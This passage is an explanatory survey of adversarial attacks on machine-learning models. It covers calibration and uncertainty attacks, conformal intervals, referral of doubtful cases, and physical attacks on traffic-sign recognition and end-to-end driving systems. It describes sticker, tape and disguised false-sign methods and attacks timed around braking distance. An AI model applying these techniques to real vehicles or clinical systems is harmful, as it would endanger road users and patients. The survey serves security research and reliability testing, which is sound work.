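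*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration got worse as networks made fewer classification errors. It recommends a simple repair called temperature scaling, in which an engineer divides all scores by one number $T$, chosen to fit a held-out set of examples. With $T=2$, the confidence in the stop sign above drops from 84% to 63%, but the label stays the same because the order of the scores does not change. In a model with two labels, the repair also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so an attacked image that had a higher confidence than a genuine one still does.

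Calibration is an average over whichever inputs someone measured. In the example, 30 of the 600 confident answers are wrong, and calibration doesn't identify which ones. An attacker who submits only images like those 30 gets a wrong answer every time, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on the whole group. The attacker can also create such images, because confidence, like the loss, is a differentiable function of the input. The targeted attacks described earlier already do this when they raise the probability of a chosen wrong label.

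An attack can also target only the confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes perturbations that raise, lower or randomize a model's confidence without changing its label. The random version produces less extreme scores that look reasonable but carry almost no information. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) applies two perturbations, each with a limit of 0.03, to a photograph of a Samoyed dog. One made the network label it an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. The other left the label correct but cut the confidence to 2.3%.

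### Confidence far from the training data

A network can give a meaningless answer with high confidence even when no one is attacking it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this follows from the design of most image networks. These networks apply a non-linear function called ReLU between layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear with a finite number of regions.

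Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. Inside that region every score is a linear function of $\alpha$, so the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. In a two-label model, for example, confidence rises from 62% to 99.3% when the gap grows from 0.5 to 5. The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided no two labels have identical weights in the region. Temperature scaling only slows the growth, and rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help, because these answers have high confidence.

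Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved every pixel value back into the valid range, and the network still gave 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. A classifier of raw sensor readings doesn't have even this limit on its inputs unless somebody adds a range check.

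### Unfamiliar conditions compared with attacks

Hein and colleagues also measured the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on several kinds of input. The last column below uses the threshold that would accept 95% of ordinary test photographs.

| Input | Mean confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 94.9% | 95% |
| Photographs from a different set of 100 classes | 76.4% | 71.5% |
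| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Test photographs altered by PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The network had no label for a house number, so all its answers for house numbers were wrong, yet the threshold would still have accepted more than three quarters of them. Mean confidence fell by about 15 points on the house numbers, whereas the attack raised it. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which is more than most studies allow, so the figure of 100% may be lower for subtler attacks. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give low confidence on noise. This lowered the mean confidence on altered photographs to 63.3%, but 59.0% of them still passed the threshold.

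Unfamiliar conditions such as fog or a new scanner affect many images at once, so an operator can use a fall in average confidence over a day as an alarm, then collect examples from the new conditions and recalibrate. Recalibrating on the old data doesn't work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, fitted the temperature on clear images and tested it under heavy cloud, where it changed one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration worse when conditions change severely.

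One altered scan among a thousand leaves the daily average where it was. To catch it, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the model's own scores, such as a second sensor or a clinician who looks at the image. (Detectors of altered inputs are another option, with weaknesses of their own.)

### Better estimates of uncertainty

Softmax confidence is the cheapest estimate of uncertainty, and researchers have proposed many others. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sorts them into five families. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction averages over that distribution. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and checks whether the answers agree. Deep ensembles compare several separately trained networks. The other two families are cheaper approximations of ensembles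 and methods that need only one run or change only the last layer. A common way to express the result is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

which is zero if one label has all the probability and largest if all labels are equally likely.

Some of these uncertainty estimates help against attacks designed only to change the predicted label. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) tested a classifier of facial attributes with the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and PGD. Accuracy collapsed, and the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, which had been stable on clean images, rose sharply.

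How well uncertainty flags wrong answers depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) averaged results over several attacks and perturbation sizes. Uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is typically less certain the further an input lies from its training examples, led to the rejection of 80.45% of wrong answers but also 15.8% of right ones. A measure based on Monte Carlo dropout led to the rejection of only 37.76% of wrong answers but no right ones.

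These estimates also come from differentiable functions of the input, so an attacker can target them too. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked the entropy of a small Bayesian neural network that read handwritten digits. Without an attack, entropy separated digits well from images of letters, which the network had never seen: it was low for digits and high for letters. The researchers then perturbed the images to raise the entropy of digits or lower that of letters. With perturbations limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5, either attack nearly removed the difference, though raising entropy was easier than lowering it.

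The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and the attackers knew everything about it, so the exact limit is weak evidence about a large medical model. But *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also found that attacks aimed at entropy exposed poor calibration in a model that adversarial training had made robust to standard attacks. The rise in dropout uncertainty under ordinary PGD is therefore reassuring only if attackers don't know that the uncertainty is being monitored.

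### Models that predict a number

A single-number forecast of an engine's RUL or a battery's SOH includes no measure of confidence, so an RUL forecast of 80 cycles looks the same whether the model is typically off by 3 cycles or by 40. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022) argue that a maintenance planner needs an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value, and they use conformal prediction to add one to the forecasts of any existing model.

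The method needs $n$ calibration examples that the model did not train on. For each one, the engineer records the absolute error $S_i=|y_i-\hat y_i|$, where $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat y_i$ the forecast. To get intervals that miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, the engineer sorts the errors and takes

$$q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest } S_i,\qquad C(x)=[\hat y-q,\ \hat y+q].$$

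With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. Suppose the calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probability. Then the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. If the model is poor, the interval is wide but still valid.

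An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the new input for the error it causes. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) obtained a $q$ of 27.89 cycles at the 90% level for a standard set of simulated jet engines, but they treat the coverage guarantee as void during an attack.

Suppose an engine has 20 cycles left and the model forecasts 25. With a margin of 28, the interval runs from 0 to 53 and contains the true value. If an attacker alters the readings so that the forecast rises to 65, the interval becomes 37 to 93. It no longer contains the true value, but the margin is still 28 cycles, so the planner gets no warning. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe variants whose width depends on the input, $\hat y\pm q\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a second trained model that predicts the size of the error. A wider interval could then serve as a warning, but an attacker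 could target $\sigma$ too. Bayesian forecasts have the same weakness. When Arce and colleagues altered a wine's reported measurements within a limit of 0.7, a Bayesian network's probability for a quality score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

The condition can also fail without an attacker. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (Liu, 2026) built 90% intervals for the state of health of 124 battery cells. Over the whole fleet, the intervals contained the true value 90.6% of the time, but for the worst cell the figure was typically only 64.2%, because readings from one cell resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the fleet. This matters to someone who replaces batteries one at a time. On cells with a different chemistry, coverage fell to 28.6%. *FlowBatt* (2026) uses a different method, which generates many possible ageing curves for a battery,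 but its 90% intervals were also too narrow and contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

Conformal prediction also works for classifiers, where it outputs a set of labels instead of an interval. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on four image datasets and found that coverage falls as the attack gets stronger. If the engineer attacks the calibration images as well, the sets become larger and coverage recovers to between 88% and 92% for a range of attack strengths around the one used in calibration. The engineer would need to know the attacker's strength in advance to get exactly 90%. Qian and Xing used the one-step gradient method throughout, so a repeated attack with the same limit would probably reduce coverage further. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that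 an attacker may also leave the right label in the set and add many wrong ones. A set that contains nearly every diagnosis is useless even though it includes the right one.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Abstention means the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes the case on, usually to a person. *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2025) simulated this for an eye disease, using confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and referring rejected images to a clinician or a second diagnostic system. A higher confidence threshold leaves fewer errors among the accepted cases but more work for the clinician. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) notes that low rejection rates matter most in practice, since a model that rejects most cases is of little use.

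Referring a model's least confident predictions to a person works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and refers the 100 least confident readings to a radiologist. If those include 40 of the errors, 10 remain among the other 900, an error rate of 1.1%. If an attacker then alters 10 of the correctly read scans among those 900 so that the model misreads them with 99% confidence, the error rate doubles to 2.2%, and the radiologist still receives the same 100 scans. Arce and colleagues ran a similar test on an equal mix of digits and letters, keeping only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, this selected mostly digits and gave high accuracy. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply no matter how few images they kept.

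Some systems train a separate model to decide who should handle each case, and this model can also be attacked. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that assigned photographs from 100 classes to either a classifier or one of three simulated experts. The attack changed only who handled each photograph, not the answers they gave. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attacker steered cases to the weakest expert. Each expert was reliable only in its own categories, so misrouting did more damage here than it would among radiologists who were all competent to read a scan. A version trained to resist the attack was 49.8% accurate under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67.0%, compared with 72.8% for the original.

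An attacker may also want the model to refer more cases to specialists. Montreuil and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a specialist who is paid per case. Someone who only wants to disrupt a clinic could make correct readings look doubtful, which Arce and colleagues found easier than the reverse. A radiologist who has time for 100 referrals a day but receives 1,000 must either fall behind or start accepting the model's answers without checking them.

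## Whether altered road signs change what a car does

A clinic can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph has only a few seconds to act. Whether an altered sign causes harm depends on how the rest of the car's software handles the model's errors during those seconds. Most studies of altered signs test only the model and count how many images it gets wrong. A few measure the system-level effect, meaning the change in what the whole car does, and their results are quite different.

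### The stickered stop sign

The most cited example in this field is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a perturbation that would work from many distances and angles and would stay on the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. They searched for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

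$$\lambda\|M\delta\|+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_i\,J\big(x_i+T_i(M\delta),\,y^*\big).$$

The last term, which matters most, averages the loss for the label the attacker wants, $y^*$, over many photographs $x_i$ of stop signs in different conditions. $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to fit each photograph, and the mask $M$ is 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To place the mask, the researchers first computed a perturbation for the whole sign and looked at where it concentrated.

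They then photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier, trained on 17 common US signs, labelled it "speed limit 45" every time. Its confidence ranged from 37% to 79% and fell below 50% in four close views from the side, so a confidence threshold would have caught some of these errors. For a more realistic test, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving straight towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres), at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the same false label to 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

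The experiment did not use a car's software or test braking or steering. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, whereas a car must first use a detector to find the sign in the full image. When they used a partly random crop instead, the classifier gave the intended false label in 70% of cases and some wrong label in 90%. They knew the classifier's weights and left black-box attacks as an open question.

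Also in July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a detector found 29% of the signs altered by their most effective method, compared with 65% of clean ones. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the perturbation made almost no difference, but the detector also missed most clean signs. The researchers had not designed these perturbations to survive a change of distance. By December, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had designed perturbations that were meant to. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reports that these fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, but the perturbations had to be large.

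### Altered signs in front of real cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested the sign reader of a production car without knowing how it worked. They computed altered speed-limit signs on their own classifiers and hoped the signs would also fool the car. Because printing full-size signs is slow, they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 candidates fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views. The researchers chose the final signs from these by hand, printed them and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

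The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign reader, and those did so on almost every lap. Some made the reader report the false speed limit the researchers had chosen, and others froze it for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

The 40% applies to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so a newly computed sign would have a much lower chance of working. But an attacker could make the same selection and needs only one good sign. Morgulis and colleagues also counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it, although a car that doesn't react to a speed limit sign has missed the limit. They recorded the sign reader's output and did not test whether the car changed speed.

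The security company McAfee got a car to change speed in tests on two 2016 Teslas, published in February 2020. It started with computed stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one at a time. Eventually, a single strip of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the camera read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on cruise control, the car took its target speed from the sign and accelerated. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee reported that the driver braked well before 85.

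Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, points out that Tesla fitted this camera only from 2014 to 2016. Stumpf also notes that the cruise control depended mainly on whether there was a car ahead, so the tape would not have made the Tesla drive into stopped traffic. A 2020 car with the supplier's latest camera was not fooled, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time". The final version of the attack also supports Gilmer and colleagues' point about simpler options, since anyone with tape could copy it without computing a gradient.

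### From detection to braking

Software that stops a car at a sign works in stages. The detector examines each camera frame, perhaps 20 a second, and draws a box around anything it classifies as a stop sign. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. It starts a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row, so that one bad frame does not make a sign appear or vanish. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, is set to require four detections and six misses. A planner then works out where the car must stop and how fast it should approach, and a controller operates the brakes. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback.

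A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. Hard braking slows a car by about 6 metres per second every second, and gentler braking by about 3.4.

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

A car travelling at 30 mph needs 15 metres to brake, so an attacker can make it run a stop sign only if the tracker has no record of the sign at that distance. Once the car is braking, missed detections make no difference, and a sign first detected within 15 metres is detected too late for the car to stop at the line. The attack's success therefore depends on what the detector finds between the furthest point at which it can detect an unaltered sign and the braking distance.

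### High error rates without a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published attacks on this whole chain. One was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method adapted to detectors. The other two, known as SIB and FTE, date from 2019 and 2022. The researchers printed full-size altered signs, set them up beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured how often each found the sign in each of nine distance bands. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

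One study tested five pairings of attack and detector. The most successful attack had hidden the road sign from its detector in 71.2% of cases and the least successful in 5.2%, but none of the five made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

One case shows why. The SIB attack hid the sign from the detector YOLO v3 in 53.1% of cases overall, but mostly at long range. Between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. If a tracker deletes a sign after six misses in a row, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is

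$$(1-0.904)^6\approx 0.0000008,$$

or less than one in a million.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and the detector, the older YOLO v2, could not find even a clean sign more than 20 metres away. Those distant bands account for nearly four fifths of the total. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. In this case, much of the gap between the model's errors and the car's behaviour arises because the figure includes errors that the attack did not cause.

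The zero result also calls for caution, because an attack with no successes in 30 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. In addition, the simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses probably come in streaks because consecutive frames have nearly the same angle and light. A tracker can compensate for scattered misses but not for a long streak. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the zero result as a main reason for closed-loop tests on physical vehicles.

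### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks had failed and found two design faults. Earlier researchers had trained each perturbation on signs of many sizes, with every size equally likely, so that it would work at many distances. But small sizes are far more common as a car approaches a sign. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has width $s=fL/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the share of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, the apparent size doubles between 40 metres and 20, and again between 20 and 10, but the first doubling takes twice as long and fills twice as many frames.

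The attacks also covered distances that don't matter. In one test, a perturbation trained on signs from 30 to 416 pixels wide hid the sign in at most about 6% of frames between 5 and 20 metres. Training on sizes from 30 to 100 pixels raised this to between 37% and 81%. Wang and colleagues therefore trained new perturbations only for distances between the braking point and the limit of detection, and weighted each size $s$ by $1/s^2$. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line, for every combination in which the car always stopped at an unaltered sign.

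| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. With YOLO v2, the car went from no violations to violations in all ten runs, although the detector's overall error rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what the car will do, and it can mislead in either direction.

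Higher speed helps the attacker because a faster car has to begin braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE attack hid the sign from YOLO v5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. *AdROD* (2026), which tests a defence in a similar simulation, reports that high speed also hampers the defence, because fewer frames contain the sign and the car covers more of its braking distance before the defence activates.

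Whether the original attacks failed also depended on how the simulated car was set up. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker's settings and the braking rate at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the redesigned one. With Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack succeeded in 20% of runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard. A car that brakes gently for its passengers' comfort needs to detect the sign sooner, which gives an attacker a better chance.

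An older attack on pedestrian detection did much better without any redesign. It used a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Redesigning the attack raised that to 82%. The simulated car relied on a camera to detect people, whereas a car with lidar would have another way to find a person in the road, though lidar would not help it read a speed limit.

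### Four cars on the market

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers tested the three attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four different cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both, which made five functions to attack. The researchers didn't know how any of the cars' sign-recognition models worked, so they prepared each attack on two public detectors. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and function (3 × 2 × 5).

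They set up the signs on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign on its display when it should have. The attack succeeded all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never in the rest, an overall rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to models that the attackers didn't know.

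Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred to unknown models only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The FTE attack failed on all four, although it had a reported transfer rate of 89.8% and had succeeded once before against an unnamed commercial car.

With only three runs, an altered sign that worked half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. At 5 mph, the cars also had much longer to detect each sign than they would in traffic. The test measured only what appeared on the display. A driver who can see the stop sign will usually stop even if the dashboard doesn't show it, but a car that brakes for signs by itself has no such backup.

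### Sign memory

While looking for the reason, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. After waiting up to a minute, they drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object after at most about three seconds without a detection, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

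Memory makes signs harder to hide. The attacker must prevent detection at every moment of the approach, because one detection is enough for the car to store the sign. For a false sign, meaning an object that the car mistakes for a sign, the opposite is true, and one detection is all the attacker needs. Divide the approach into $m$ moments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If $h_j$ is the chance that the real sign stays hidden at moment $j$, and $g_j$ the chance that the car detects the false one, then

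$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P(\text{false sign stored})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-g_j),$$

provided that the moments are independent. With ten moments, hiding a sign with 90% success at each one works

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$$

of the time, while a false sign with only 10% success at each one works

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

of the time. Ten is a plausible number. A car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so each moment would last 0.22 seconds, and the experiments showed that one second is long enough for a car to store a sign, without finding the minimum.

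An attack's average success over all distances can hide how rarely it works at some of them. When Wang and colleagues attacked a detector whose weights they knew, FTE hid the sign in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3.1% of those between 15 and 20 metres. Taking memory into account, they estimate its success at 5.2%. For the SIB method, they estimate 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for producing a false one. If the attacker doesn't know the model, the SIB estimates fall to 12.4% and 64.2%.

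The formulas assume independence, and the results change a lot without it. If a perturbation either works throughout an approach or not at all, hiding the sign in the example above succeeds 90% of the time and the false sign succeeds 10% of the time, as the simple averages suggest. Real approaches probably fall between these two cases. In the garage tests, all three runs agreed for each of the 30 combinations, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the particular sign and car than on moment-to-moment chance.

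Memory also can't fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. The attacks may have transferred poorly to the other cars' models.

### False signs since then

If false signs are easier than hidden ones, commercial cars should be more vulnerable to them, and a later test supports this. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that pass for street art or logos but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. They drove two production cars of different brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a limit of 5 km/h or a warning of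 children crossing. (Written commands on signs, which can mislead models that read text, are a different kind of attack.)

The disguise only partly worked. Of 121 people shown the pictures designed to be detected as stop signs, 21% thought they contained a real stop sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Like the garage tests, the drives took place on a sunny afternoon, and the researchers recorded the display rather than the car's speed.

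In simulation, the new pictures made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, whereas three older versions of the attack never did. The older SIB picture worked only within about 15 metres, which was too late to influence the car's decision, while the new one worked from 30 metres. One detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but the car brakes only if it detects the sign early enough. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which tests pedestrians wearing T-shirts that imitate a stop sign, also checks separately whether the model reports a sign and whether the simulated car stops completely.

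### What each view can claim

Some model errors do change what the car does, which supports those who see a safety hazard. A strip of tape made a real Tesla accelerate, and attacks designed around the braking distance made a simulated car run stop signs. Those who see a hazard also find little reassurance in the 6.67% figure, because it describes an attacker who prints one sign without testing it first. Someone who rented the vulnerable car and tried all six altered stop signs would have found two that worked in every run, and could expect those two to work on other cars of that model with the same software.

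Sceptics can reply that ordinary engineering stopped most of the published attacks. Trackers and sign memory, which help a car cope with missed frames and passing trucks, also blocked attacks that had looked strong in tests of the model alone. In the tests on real cars, only the tape was shown to change how the car drove, and it needed an old camera and a driver who switched on cruise control. False signs are harder to dismiss because sign memory helps the attacker in that case, but a sceptic can still say that a genuine stop sign held up at the roadside would have the same effect. Disguising the sign as a picture mainly adds deniability, and only for the minority of pictures that people would take for ordinary street art.

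For people who use attacks to test reliability, the most useful result is that a stop-sign detector's errors matter most just before the braking point. The detector can miss most frames at 40 metres or at 5 without consequences, so developers should look for errors just before that point, whether they come from stickers, glare or a dirty lens. Similarly, a camera that reads 35 as 85 because of two inches of black tape might make the same mistake because of a scratch or a splash of mud.

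## Attacks on driving models that read text, judge depth or steer directly

Trackers and sign memory defeated most of the published sign attacks because they process the detector's output before it reaches the software that moves the car. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector whose output a tracker could check, so their protection depends on their other software and sensors.

### How the newer designs work

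A modular system, like the one in the stop-sign simulations, has separate parts for detection, tracking and planning, and each passes on something an engineer can inspect, such as a box around a pedestrian. An end-to-end model takes in camera images, often with lidar data and the car's speed, and directly outputs driving commands or a planned path. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues explain in *AD²* (2026) that developers can then train the whole chain together, whereas errors in a modular system build up from one part to the next. But an end-to-end model works internally with long lists of numbers that have no fixed meaning, so a tracker has no boxes to follow.

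Many of these models still hand over to ordinary software at the end. They output waypoints, which are points the car should pass through next, and a PID controller turns these into commands. If $e(t)$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoints, the steering command is

$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Depending on the three constants, the car may follow a sudden change in the waypoints closely or hardly at all.

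Other designs reason about the scene using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. In DriveLM, for example, a VLM receives images from six cameras and answers questions about what is ahead, what other road users will do and how the car should respond. The final answer is a command such as "brake" or "turn left".

### When other software overrules the model

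*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fooling the model is enough to misdirect the car. The researchers used three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the Leaderboard, a public competition held in the driving simulator CARLA. All three rely only on cameras to perceive the road. The researchers knew the models' weights and left the programs' code unchanged. They placed computed patches in the simulated street and had each program drive past them.

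Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. Patches designed to steer it into the opposite lane, or to make it miss a turn, failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they did change the direction the models chose. Both programs compare that direction, $\theta_m$, with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, $\theta_g$. In simplified form, they steer towards

$$\theta=\begin{cases}\theta_m & \text{if } |\theta_m-\theta_g|\le c,\\ \theta_g & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

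where $c$ is a limit that the developers chose. To imitate a perfect attack, Wong and colleagues replaced TCP's chosen direction with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. The patches worked on TCP only after the researchers switched off the rule. NEAT kept turning correctly even without the rule, probably because of its PID controller, although a constant false direction did get through. By the researchers' count, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

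The difference between stopping and steering makes sense, because a route specifies where to go but not how fast. A sudden stop doesn't conflict with the route, and is often the right response to something in the road. The stopping attacks were also sensitive to detail. Against TCP, a patch computed without correcting for the simulator's lighting had no effect.

TCP did much worse against an attacker who could keep adjusting the pattern. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that drives ahead of the victim and changes the picture on its rear screen according to how the victim moves. The victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with TCP driving, and also on 34 with SimLingo, a model that also processes language. TCP followed the attacker on all 13 routes with one intersection, but on only 10 of the 13 with three.

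A fixed patch has only a few seconds to work, while a screen stays in view and its image can be adjusted if the response is weak. That may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may also have run TCP with different settings. A GPS rule like the one Wong and colleagues describe should have intervened when the victim drove straight where its route turned left.

### Other sensors do not always help

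Transfuser and Interfuser, also from the Leaderboard, combine cameras with lidar. Sahu and colleagues distorted only the camera images. One distortion was like the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's image stabiliser. They measured the result with the Leaderboard's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

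| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser finished the route in the second and third rows, so its collisions can be worked out from its scores. A score of 36 means that it hit two vehicles ($0.6^2=0.36$), and 18 means that it also hit a pedestrian. Blurring every 11th frame affects about two frames a second, and a tracker in a modular system would probably have kept following objects through those frames.

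These results come from a single 1,130-metre route, and chance seems to have played a large part. When the researchers simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser got a perfect score in three of nine settings, better than it did with clean images. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its commands. The controller also slowed it so much on the unaltered route that it ran out of time.

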